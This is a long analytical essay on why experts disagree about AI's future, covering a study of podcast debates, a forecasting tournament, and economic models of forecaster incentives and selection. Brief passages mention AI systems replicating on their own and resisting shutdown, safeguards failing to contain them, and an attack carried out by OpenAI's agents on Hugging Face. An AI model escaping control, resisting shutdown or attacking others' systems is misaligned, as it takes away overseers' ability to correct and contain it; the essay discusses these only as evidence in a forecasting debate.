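No test result can refute Searle's doubt, since he could deny that a machine was intelligent even if it did every human job. But most forecasts concern what machines can do, so his argument gives little reason to predict later dates. Acemoglu's caution is also still reasonable, but it gives as much reason to distrust long-range forecasts of failure as forecasts of success.

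### Breaking arguments into premises

Koçak and colleagues, who work at business schools, studied what experts on opposite sides of these debates disagree about. They used interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, which often last two to three hours and feature many of the best-known optimists and pessimists. They covered all but two of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

They treat an opinion as a conclusion that follows from a chain of premises. Each premise is one of five kinds:

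| Kind of premise | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | What a term means or includes | Controlling superintelligence permanently amounts to building a "perpetual safety machine" (Yampolskiy) |
| Factual | What is or was the case | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely (Yampolskiy, unstated) |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) |
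| Causal | What leads to what | A personal AI assistant will block persuasive attacks, as a spam filter does (LeCun) |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Real human interaction is preferable to interaction with AI (Andrew Huberman) |

Three language models did the extraction. DeepSeek and Claude separately summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then GPT-4.1 compared the summaries with the transcript and wrote a final version. DeepSeek and Claude next listed the conclusions in that version, found the premises behind each one and linked them into chains, and GPT-4.1 again made the final decision. This produced 1,943 relevant conclusions, and a typical chain had about five premises.

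The models also supplied the unstated premises that a speaker's argument needed to work. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one such premise. Speakers stated more than 90% of their facts and forecasts, but left 42.5% of their value judgements and 39.7% of their definitions unstated. They may have thought these too obvious to mention, even when their opponents would have rejected them.

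Two doctoral students checked the chains from 30 randomly chosen summaries. In November 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains, and they found the models had missed some arguments. In June 2026, they checked new output from the same 30 summaries and accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation. Neither found any invented content.

These checks are encouraging but limited. The students compared the chains with model-written summaries, not with the transcripts, so they would not have noticed if a summary had left out an argument. The main results also depend on a later step that used the models to judge which premises conflict. For that step, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models' answers matched one another, which is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

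To compare the two sides, the models paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. For each pair, they checked whether one person could hold both conclusions, and if not, they looked for the premises that conflicted. They then checked which of these conflicts would disappear if the speakers settled another one. A conflict that did not depend on any other counted as a root.

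The table shows the kinds of root disagreement the models found. The figures in brackets are the shares expected if people disagreed about each kind of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

| | Extinction | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | 209 | 120 | 98 |
| Pairs that truly conflict | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
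| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

Disagreements about causes and forecasts make up about two thirds of the root disagreements on extinction and more than four fifths of those on jobs. Speakers rely heavily on facts about the present but seldom dispute them. On jobs, they mainly disagree about whether new work will replace the old, as it did after earlier inventions.

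Speakers disagree much more about values when the subject is human relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman questions whether comfort from an artificial partner is as good as comfort from a person, though he does not dispute the reductions she has measured. Better measurements of loneliness would not settle that question.

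This contrast is uncertain because the 33.4% for values counts all disagreements about relationships, not only root ones, and is not statistically significantly above the expected share. The same is true of definitions. Causal disagreements are still the largest group on relationships. Only about a quarter of the pairs on relationships conflict at all. For example, an optimist who expects AI companions to comfort lonely widowers and a pessimist who expects them to isolate teenagers may both be right.

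One debate can also mix several kinds of disagreement. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about the causal questions of whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average is good enough if it badly harms some of them, which could remain open even if economists settled the causal questions.

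### LeCun and Yampolskiy on extinction

LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and manageable, and Yampolskiy that controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run. Both consider extinction unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues report seven conflicts between their premises, of which three are roots:

- **A forecast about speed.** LeCun expects a gradual progression in which developers first build systems as smart as a cat and add safeguards at each level. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving, eventually modify themselves and come into contact with malicious people.
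- **A causal claim about defence.** LeCun thinks many organisations will build AI at once, so people can use well-behaved systems against rogue ones. Yampolskiy replies that this is no help if the first serious failure is fatal.
- **A factual claim about history.** LeCun says countermeasures have always followed new technologies. Yampolskiy thinks this pattern holds only for failures that people can recover from.

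The other four conflicts supposedly depend on the forecast about speed. One is about which analogy fits AI. LeCun compares it to the turbojet, which engineers made safe over decades by improving it, without first discovering a general principle of safety. Yampolskiy prefers his analogy of a perpetual motion machine, which no amount of improvement could make work.

The analysis is useful, but the roots it lists are less distinct than they appear. Yampolskiy relies on the same premise in the second and third, that existential risks allow no second chance, so these two may be a single disagreement. The two forecasts in the first root are also compatible, because AI could improve gradually and still end up modifying itself. Even if both men agreed that progress would be gradual, Yampolskiy could still say that no verification method reaches 100% certainty. Several conflicts that supposedly depend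 on the roots would therefore remain.

The deeper disagreement is probably over whether people can recover from AI failures. If they can, LeCun's step-by-step method works as it did for turbojets. But if a single failure could be final, gradual progress helps only if developers find every fatal flaw before it causes one.

LeCun's optimism about safety depends partly on his doubts about current methods, though the two belong to different outlooks. He says developers could build a rule such as "obey humans" into the kind of AI he favours, but concedes that they could not build it into large language models. This part of his reassurance will no longer apply if he is wrong to doubt that language models can reach human level. One of the main optimistic arguments about extinction in the podcast, made by ten speakers, also rests on doubts about capability, since it holds that no credible path to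 superintelligence exists in the near term.

### What months of deliberation changed

Podcast guests rarely have to answer their opponents directly. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought the two sides together. For its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, reported in July 2023, it asked specialists and superforecasters about the main risks to humanity. Sarma and colleagues note that the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured deliberation.

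The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller project on AI alone, which it describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree. This one involved 22 people over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were "concerned" specialists, recruited through staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community. The other eleven, nine superforecasters and two specialists, were "sceptics". Participants read background material, debated online and by video call, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

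| Median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group changed its forecasts. Many participants said arguments from the project had not caused their changes. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

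Unlike doubters, the sceptics expected powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. Their median probability of it arriving by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. In this respect, the sceptics resemble pragmatists, who also expect people to stay in charge of very capable machines.

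The two groups' forecasts were closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in population or well-being. The median probability was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics, many of whom found their own estimates worryingly high. Because the period and the definition changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the narrower gap.

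The groups also started from different precedents. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as humans' arrival was for large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

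An argument with many steps can support either side, depending on which outcome needs more things to happen. One reader of the project's full report quotes the concerned group as saying that "non-extinction requires many things to go right". If survival requires five independent conditions, each with a 90% chance, the chance of survival is about 59%. If extinction requires five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the chance of extinction is about 3%. People who agree on how difficult each step is can therefore reach very different forecasts if they disagree about which outcome is the default.

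The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. Even so, answering one of the top cruxes would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The concerned group cared most about evidence on progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or real examples of AI seeking power.

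The lack of convergence does not make the project a failure by the usual standard for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a study of researchers who had completed such collaborations, reports that the most common result was a better understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. The sample excludes collaborations that broke down, so it probably makes the method look better than it is.

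Koçak and colleagues cite the project as independent support for their finding that experts disagree mainly about causes and forecasts. The two results are consistent, but the support is weaker than it seems because the institute asked both groups for the probability of the same events, which gave differences in values little chance to appear. Two participants could have given identical forecasts even if one thought a peaceful handover to AI would be wonderful and the other thought it would be monstrous.

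### Assumptions about history

Fisher and Severini look for the source of the dispute in beliefs about history. They divide both the transformationalists and their opponents, the sceptics, into strong and weak groups. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil consider the change inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom consider it likely. Weak sceptics such as Theodore Modis make long-range predictions of their own but expect growth to level off. Strong sceptics such as the philosopher Margaret Boden think long-range predictions are not worth making.

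Fisher and Severini think three questions underlie these positions. The first is whether intelligence is possible without biology and whether people could recognise it. The second is how much history a forecaster should use, since a ten-year trend and a ten-thousand-year trend can point to different futures. The third is whether new ideas will appear faster than new obstacles. If they do, progress accelerates. Otherwise, it settles into a steady pace or stagnates.

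Their second question helps to explain the institute's results. The sceptics took the usual pace of change in human societies as their precedent for AI, while the concerned group took the history of species. Both patterns are real, and neither group could prove that its own was the right comparison.

Fisher and Severini go too far when they conclude that science cannot answer any of the three questions, because researchers can measure whether research is getting harder and whether AI is making it faster. They also write that anyone who thinks AGI is near must believe in exponential technological progress, but steady progress would be enough if AI is already close to human level.

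### What would settle the disagreements

Sarma and colleagues are more hopeful that evidence can resolve disagreements. They discuss what would settle each of the three disputes, or "cruxes", behind their archetypes: capability (whether current methods are enough), takeoff (the pace of progress after AI reaches human level) and diffusion (the pace of economic change). None of these is about safety, so LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on all three and still disagree about extinction. The table therefore adds control as a fourth crux, based on that disagreement and on the institute's project.

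| Crux | Whom it mainly divides | Evidence for one side | Evidence for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Doubters from everyone else | Models trained for $10 billion or more still fail on unfamiliar problems | The same models reason well about unfamiliar problems, causes and long tasks |
| Takeoff | Optimists and many pessimists from pragmatists | AI does most AI research, but progress does not speed up | AI does most AI research, and progress speeds up sharply |
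| Diffusion | Optimists from pragmatists | Very capable AI leaves output almost unchanged for years | Very capable AI quickly overcomes obstacles to its own adoption |
| Control | Pessimists from optimists and pragmatists | Systems that could escape or resist shutdown exist, and strong safeguards contain them | Such systems defeat the best known safeguards |

Rising benchmark scores will do little to settle the disagreement over capability, because both sides expect them. The useful evidence is performance on problems unlike anything in the training data. Tests of this are hard to design because developers start to train for any test that becomes well known.

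Disagreement about takeoff speed depends partly on definitions. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if AI goes from human level to superintelligence within days, and slow if this takes decades. The researcher Paul Christiano instead uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be an extraordinary boom.

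Steady improvement can also look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps and an AI must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step, that rises to 60%. Researchers who studied apparent jumps in language models' abilities found that many became smooth curves once they replaced all-or-nothing scores with finer ones. So LeCun could be right that AI improves gradually, and people could still have little warning before it could do something dangerous.

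The most direct evidence on takeoff would be the share of AI research done by AI. But Sarma and colleagues point out that AI companies hold most of the data, and that a rising share may only keep progress at its current pace. Self-reported productivity is a poor substitute for measurement. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

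Of the points that divide the outlooks, the speed of diffusion may take the longest to settle. A long delay before AI raises productivity would be weak evidence that it never will, since electricity also took a long time to do so. Those who expect rapid diffusion can also argue that we can learn little from today's AI about systems that could solve their own adoption problems.

Evidence against the pessimists' view on control can only accumulate slowly, because most of them also expect no catastrophe until AI becomes much more capable. Demonstrations of danger are more informative. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is the sort of real-world event that the institute's sceptics said could change their minds, although it did not show that AI can replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. People could recover from the failure, as LeCun expects, and the pragmatists attribute it to the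 safeguards, which were weak.

Experts may respond to each other as well as to the evidence. For both groups in the institute's project, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. If colleagues influence an expert's forecast this much, where the expert works could affect the forecast even when their arguments are sincere.

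## Why a forecast might follow the forecaster's job

Suppose an engineer at an AI company expects AGI by 2030 and an economist at a university expects it after 2060. The engineer may give an early date because her company rewards it, or she may have joined the company because she already thought AGI was close. She may also have seen a model that the public has not. The two dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

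An incentive effect occurs when forecasters change the forecast they state because they gain from doing so. A selection effect is a difference between groups that arises because people with certain beliefs are more likely to join one group, or to answer surveys as members of it. A knowledge effect is a difference that arises because one group has better or different information. An incentive effect is a reason to discount a forecast, and a knowledge effect is a reason to give it more weight. A selection effect alone is not a reason to do either.

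### What different forecasters stand to gain

Forecasts can bring investment, staff, grants, readers or favourable rules. Company leaders have an obvious incentive, because an investor who expects AI to do most office work within five years will pay more for shares in an AI company than one who expects a better search engine. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress that people in policy circles often treat talk of AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy. According to Fisher and Severini, she added that the scientists and engineers at large technology companies pursue AGI as an entirely serious goal.

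Warning that AI could end humanity can help an AI company too, by making its product seem extraordinarily powerful. Strict rules may also hurt its small competitors more than large ones. The investor Marc Andreessen uses the term "self-interested opportunists" for chief executives who give such warnings and would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals. But Andreessen invests in AI himself, so he may gain from lighter rules.

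Safety researchers depend on funders who take the dangers seriously. A researcher who concluded that the risk was tiny would weaken the case for her own grant. So would one who concluded that the problem was unsolvable, since funders would have little reason to support more work on it. Her financial interest therefore favours the view that the danger is serious but more research could reduce it.

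Academic critics can win an audience by contradicting AI companies, and a scientist with a rival method benefits if people believe that language models have reached a dead end. Yann LeCun, for example, has proposed his own alternative to them. He may have developed it after concluding that language models would fail, so having a rival method doesn't show that self-interest shaped his forecast.

Authors can sell a book about paradise or extinction more easily than one that predicts moderate change over several decades. The pragmatic outlook suits consultants well, because their clients must expect enough change to need advice, but not so much that advice would be useless.

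Research organisations have interests of their own. Sarma and colleagues advise governments and philanthropists to pay for much more independent testing of AI, and they list their employer, RAND, among the organisations that do such work. RAND could therefore benefit from their advice, though the advice may still be right. They disclose that RAND paid for their review from its own income and from philanthropic gifts, and state that donors have no influence over its findings.

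Almost any forecast about AI would benefit someone, so a critic can almost always find a motive afterwards. Self-interest is a real explanation only if it predicts something, such as who will give the boldest forecasts or how a forecast will change when the forecaster's stake in it changes.

### How a shared prize creates disagreement

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) shows that people who forecast economic growth can disagree in public even when they all believe the same thing.

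Their explanation starts from two things employers want from an economic forecaster. Managers need accurate forecasts for planning, but a firm also gains publicity when its economist does best in a well-known survey. *Business Week* used to print a profile and photograph of the economist who had come closest the year before. The newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* held an annual dinner to honour its winner. The press had little reason to embarrass the forecasters who did worst, since those forecasters might stop taking part.

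Suppose that 100 forecasters all believe outcome A has a probability of 0.7 and outcome B a probability of 0.3. Each announces one outcome, and those who prove right share a prize of $100,000 equally. If all 100 announced A, each would have a 70% chance of $1,000, which is worth $700 on average. A lone forecaster who switched to B would have a 30% chance of the whole prize, worth $30,000 on average. Others would then switch too, and each switch would reduce the amount that each forecaster in the B group could expect to win.

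The switching stops when 70 forecasters announce A and 30 announce B, because the expected share of the prize is then the same for both:

0.7/70 = 0.3/30 = 0.01

Everyone now expects $1,000, and anyone who changed sides would expect slightly less. A journalist who counted the announcements would report that 30% of experts expect B, although they all think A is more likely.

In general, if forecasters care only about publicity, then n(x) = N × f(x), where N is the number of forecasters, f(x) is the probability they all give to outcome x, and n(x) is the number who announce x as their forecast. The share of forecasters who announce an outcome then equals the probability they all give it. If they care only about accuracy, they all announce the same forecast.

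Most employers care about both. When the forecast is a number, such as next year's growth rate, the average wage of someone who announces x is:

w* − s(μ − x)² + bP × f(x)/n(x)

Here w* is a base wage, μ is the average outcome that everyone expects, and s measures how heavily the employer penalises errors. P is the value of the publicity, and b measures how much of it reaches the forecaster. Forecasts move closer to μ as s rises and spread out as b rises.

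A penalty for errors has a similar effect in the example with two outcomes. If employers deduct $2,000 for a wrong forecast, announcing B costs $800 more on average than announcing A, and the forecasters settle at 82 for A and 18 for B. The penalty would have to exceed about $73,000 to deter every forecaster from announcing B, so a large shared prize can sustain some dissent even when employers care a lot about accuracy.

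Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 growth forecasts that 129 firms gave to the *Blue Chip* newsletter between 1976 and 1995. They expected independent forecasters, who most need publicity, to differ most from the consensus, and industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for internal planning, to differ least. On average, the independents' forecasts differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points and the corporations' by 0.37.

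Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records. Forecasters could have improved their accuracy by staying close to it. Many did not, perhaps because they wanted publicity or were overconfident.

The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were more or less optimistic than the consensus. This is evidence against the assumption that people forecast whatever would suit their employer.

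However, the economist Takatoshi Ito did find such a bias in exchange-rate forecasts. Forecasters tended to predict rates that would benefit their employers, which Ito called "wishful expectations", leaving open whether the bias was deliberate. When a country's currency rises, its importers gain and its exporters lose, whereas Laster and colleagues could not divide their firms so clearly by how much they gain from strong growth. The AI industry resembles the currency market in this respect, because a forecast of early AGI helps a company that is raising money to build it and hurts one that sells an alternative.

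The prize model fits AI less well for another reason. A growth forecast can be checked within about a year, but someone who predicts AGI for 2045 may have retired by then. Laster and colleagues also describe the "Rolodex hypothesis", named after a card index of contacts. It holds that journalists and business people seek out extreme opinions whether or not they prove correct, so a forecaster can do well as a permanent optimist or pessimist. An AI forecaster with that kind of reputation could keep it even if AGI never arrived.

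### Herding to protect a reputation

Concern for reputation can also draw forecasts together. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses a forecaster who wants people to think she is well informed. Suppose people generally expect AGI in 2045, but her private evidence points to 2035. If the two are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 2040.

If the forecaster announces her best guess of 2040, an audience that trusts her will work backwards and infer that her evidence pointed to 2035. When AGI arrives, people will judge her by how close they think her evidence was to the true date. She expects to look better informed if they believe it pointed to 2040, so she announces the middle of 2042, halfway between 2040 and the general expectation of 2045.

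Ottaviani and Sørensen also analyse a contest in which the closest forecast wins. Many rivals will give dates near 2045, so a forecaster gains by choosing a date further from it. The table applies Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas to the same example.

| Aim | Weight on private evidence | Announced date |
|---|---|---|
| Honest accuracy | 50% | 2040 |
| Reputation, with a trusting audience | 25% | Mid-2042 |
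| Winning a contest with very many rivals | 62% | Late 2038 |

All three forecasts come from the same evidence. Their dates differ by less than four years here, but they would differ more if the private evidence were further from the general expectation.

This kind of herding stops working once the audience expects it, because people then correct for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that forecasts in this situation end up vague rather than biased. In their simplest case, the forecaster reveals only whether her evidence is above or below the general expectation. A claim that AGI "could come within a few years" is similarly vague, although an honest forecaster who was very unsure might use the same words.

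Forecasters feel pressure to herd only when there is a shared expectation to herd towards. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, describes a laboratory experiment in which people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. The date of AGI is very uncertain, which should weaken herding across the field. But herding could still be strong within a single company or research community whose members mostly agree. People who know they are unusually good forecasters may instead exaggerate how far they differ from the general expectation, because well-informed forecasts tend to lie further from it.

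Contestants move too far from the general expectation, while forecasters who herd stay too close to it. Studies cited by Ottaviani and Sørensen found the contest pattern among professional forecasters. Nobody can yet test forecasts of AGI dates this way, but researchers could test short-term forecasts, such as those of next year's benchmark scores.

Neither model covers a forecaster who wants to influence what the audience does, such as persuading it to invest. Ottaviani and Sørensen set such "partisan" forecasters aside, yet this is the motive critics most often attribute to AI companies. A later handbook chapter by Marinovic and colleagues (2013) combines reputation, competition and this kind of bias in one model.

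### Companies that both forecast and invest

Investment can make a company's forecast more believable. Sarma and colleagues point out that large technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. By comparison, Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade. A company that wanted only publicity could get it for far less, so the spending is some evidence that its leaders believe their forecasts.

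The firms that invest the most are often the ones that make the boldest forecasts. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against treating the forecasts and the investment as independent evidence for each other. A bold forecast helps a company raise money, and spending that money makes the forecast look more credible, which makes it easier to raise more.

Fear of competitors could also explain much of the spending. A company's directors who see only a 10% chance of AGI within five years could still reasonably invest heavily if they expect to lose their whole business should a rival build it first. The largest technology companies also have few other places to put so much money.

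Sarma and colleagues also worry about who produces the evidence behind forecasts. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. People who extrapolate from such scores may absorb the bias even if they have no stake in the companies, although neither case involves a false forecast.

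Much of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research has the same problem, because it comes from company researchers with reason to emphasise AI's contribution. Prediction markets are not a complete remedy, because so few people trade on distant events that a wealthy trader with a stake in AI could move the price to sway public opinion. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

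A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Gordon Moore's observation about transistors became a target for the semiconductor industry, because each company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. If forecasts of early AGI attract enough money and talent, AGI may arrive sooner than it otherwise would, so a self-interested forecaster could still turn out to be right.

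### Who joins and who leaves

A survey can find that AI company staff and other people make very different forecasts even if no job has changed anyone's mind. For example, if 200 of 1,000 graduates expect AGI within ten years, half of those 200 might join AI companies, compared with 5% of the other 800. The companies would then have 140 recruits, 71% of whom expect AGI within ten years, compared with 12% of the remaining 860 graduates.

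People may choose employers who share their views on AI, since AI companies and safety groups make their beliefs public. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible has little reason to join a company whose stated mission is to build it, and someone who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to join a group that tries to prevent a catastrophe. Departures can widen the gap in outlook between companies and safety groups, as when Hinton left Google and made its staff slightly more hopeful on average.

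Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, because pessimists about its progress are less likely to enter it. If so, even a survey that every researcher answered would not show what equally able scientists in other fields would think if they studied the question.

Selection and incentives are hard to separate because they often work together. A company may recruit people who already believe in its mission, then promote those who express the belief most confidently. The recruits were sincere when they arrived, but they would have more to lose than an outsider if they later abandoned the belief.

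### What insiders and economists know

People at AI companies see models before the public does, along with failed experiments and techniques their employers never publish. If what they see is better than outsiders expect, insiders should forecast earlier dates, and others would be wrong to dismiss those dates as hype. The gap between the two groups' forecasts should then shrink once outsiders can use the same models. If it doesn't, private information is probably not the main cause.

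Economists, by contrast, have the advantage of knowing how slowly inventions such as electricity spread, which AI researchers rarely need to know for their own work.

AI researchers and economists may also be answering different questions, as optimists and pragmatists often do. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists usually forecast when it will change the economy. Some of the apparent disagreement would disappear if everyone forecast the same event.

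Knowing how AI works doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting when it will reach human level. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' or from past predictions that had failed. This weakens the case for trusting insiders about distant dates. The finding applies less to forecasts for the next year or two, when the unreleased models insiders have seen are more relevant.

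### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had earlier written a history of nuclear missile guidance, argues that the people with the fewest doubts about a technology are its committed users, who support it but rely on other people's results. In his account, the makers have considerable doubts because they know how many assumptions lie behind each result. People who distrust the institutions behind the technology, or who support a rival one, have the most doubts. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology therefore has a trough in the middle.

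Engineers who test an AI model know whether a high score depended on an unusual prompt. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that developers often report such scores and that outside testers often get much lower ones. An investor or a customer may see only the reported score. If the trough applies to AI, the most confident forecasts should come from executives, investors and consultants who depend on AI but do not build it.

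A chief executive who trained as a scientist and still follows the research closely is harder to place. The trough also describes certainty about whether a technology works, not whether its effects will be good, so two people who rely on the same published scores could be equally sure that AI will be powerful and still disagree about whether it will be a disaster. Missile accuracy is a property of a machine that exists, but engineers who know the defects of today's AI models may know little more than anyone else about machines that nobody has built.

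### Temperament and conviction

Hinton said the split is a matter of disposition and mood, which is plausible because the evidence about AGI is so open to interpretation. One reader of a safety test may notice that the safeguards mostly worked, while another notices the one failure. Temperament could also explain why forecasts differ between employers, if anxious people prefer safety research and confident people prefer start-ups.

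Attitudes to risk could similarly affect how bold a forecast is. Laster and colleagues suggest that cautious forecasters may accept lower average pay for a steadier income, and so stay close to the consensus. But one scientist's description of his own mood is weak evidence for a general theory. A stable temperament also can't explain why Hinton joined Google in 2013 and waited until 2023 to leave over his fears. Something else must have changed, most likely the state of AI.

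Political conviction may also shape forecasts. Fisher and Severini report that the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace techno-optimism to an ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics, while Andreessen dismisses some pessimists as naive ideologues. People seem much more willing to explain their opponents' forecasts this way than their own.

There is better evidence that conviction affects forecasts of economic growth. The economists Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert compared forecasters in a *Wall Street Journal* survey by party affiliation (Marginal Revolution, *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, 2025). When a Republican was president, forecasters with Republican ties predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than those with Democratic ties. The Republican forecasters were also less accurate under Republican presidents. The bias did not extend to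 forecasts of inflation or unemployment.

Most forecasters keep the same jobs when the president changes, so their employers can hardly explain this gap. These forecasters were professionals, and their mistakes became public within a year. AGI experts' mistakes may take decades to show, which gives their convictions more room to influence their forecasts.

### Why jobs might matter little

The link between jobs and forecasts may be weaker than all these explanations assume. If employers largely determined forecasts, people in the same organisation should mostly agree, but Sarma and colleagues observe that they often do not.

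Groups can differ on average even when their members disagree widely. Suppose company researchers expect AGI ten years earlier than academics on average, and the answers within each group have a standard deviation of 20 years. If the groups are the same size, the type of employer explains only about 6% of the variation in dates. If the answers within each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen company researcher would give an earlier date than a randomly chosen academic only about 64% of the time. Knowing someone's employer would only slightly improve a guess about their forecast.

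A weak link between job and forecast across thousands of researchers could also hide a strong one among a few prominent people. A junior engineer's opinion about 2040 has little effect on her salary, but a chief executive's can affect the value of the whole company.

### What each explanation predicts

Several explanations can apply to one person. An anxious student might join a safety group because of her temperament, learn about alarming test results there, and later find that she would lose her job if she changed her mind. A single survey that compares employers would record only her current forecast. To separate the explanations, researchers need to follow people as they change jobs, compare their public and private statements, or see how they respond when new information becomes available to everyone.

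| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in a particular future | Forecasts move in the direction that benefits the forecaster, and move again when the stake changes | The same forecasts in private, or after the person gives up the stake |
| Publicity | People who need attention give extreme forecasts, both hopeful and alarming | People who need attention stay as close to the consensus as everyone else |
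| Reputation | Forecasts cluster around the shared expectation or become vague | Precise, unusual forecasts from people with much to lose |
| Selection | People held their views before they joined, and keep them after they leave | New recruits resemble other people and change only after joining |
| Knowledge | Insiders are more accurate, and the gap shrinks when their information becomes public | Insiders are no more accurate, or the gap remains after outsiders catch up |
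| Distance | Committed users of AI are more certain than its makers | Certainty rises steadily with closeness to the research |
| Temperament | People who are hopeful or gloomy about AI are also hopeful or gloomy about unrelated subjects | Outlook on AI is unrelated to outlook on anything else |
| Little effect of jobs | Colleagues disagree far more than the averages for different employers do | Knowing the employer is enough to predict most forecasts |

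## How forecasts differ by profession and employer

Researchers have compared the AI forecasts of technologists with those of economists and writers, company staff with academics, and safety researchers with colleagues outside safety. The groups differ, often in the direction one would expect, but people with the same job usually differ from one another far more than the groups do.

### Technologists, economists and writers

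The most detailed comparison of professions is about the future of work. Dries, Luyckx and Rogiers, in *Imagining the (Distant) Future of Work*, analysed 485 Belgian press articles from 2015 to 2021 and surveyed 570 people. Their results only partly fit the description of technologists as optimists, economists as sceptics and writers as pessimists.

The three labels come from earlier research, in which optimists expect AI to extend human work, pessimists expect mass unemployment, and sceptics expect a future much like the present. Dries and colleagues mention these types but did not sort articles or people into them. They identified seven narratives about the future of work and recorded which ones each article discussed. They also recorded how far away the article placed the future, who its main narrator was, whether it presented a narrative as good or bad, and whether its outlook was positive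 or negative.

They then combined the last two codes to judge how likely the press thought each narrative was. For example, 103 of the 107 articles on mass unemployment presented it as bad, and 61 had a positive outlook, so they labelled it "bad but unlikely". This step is questionable, because a writer could expect mass unemployment and still believe that a basic income would make everything turn out well. Some labels also depend on a difference of very few articles. Rule by data and algorithms counts as "bad and likely" because 131 articles had a negative outlook and 126 a positive one.

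The professional groups are broad too. The technologists include Françoise Chombar, who founded a chip company, and Luc Steels, who directed a university AI laboratory. The writers include David Graeber, an anthropology professor, and Ryan Avent, an editor at *The Economist*. The groups therefore reflect people's fields or reputations rather than their employers.

People who discuss a narrative do not necessarily believe it. Economists were the main narrators in 98 of the 485 articles overall, but in 51 of the 107 about mass unemployment, and they mostly argued against that narrative. Fons Leroy, who ran the public employment service in Flanders, said the alarming studies had confused tasks with jobs. Steels also thought people greatly exaggerated the danger. But the historian Philipp Blom, whom Dries and colleagues count among the writers, thought machines could replace people in every occupation.

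Many technologists and writers supported a universal basic income, while several economists called the idea nonsense. All three groups claimed to rely on facts, and they often cited the same ones. The economist Peter De Keyzer said that growth since the Industrial Revolution had raised income per person more than tenfold. Avent pointed out that British wages did not increase during the first century of industrialisation.

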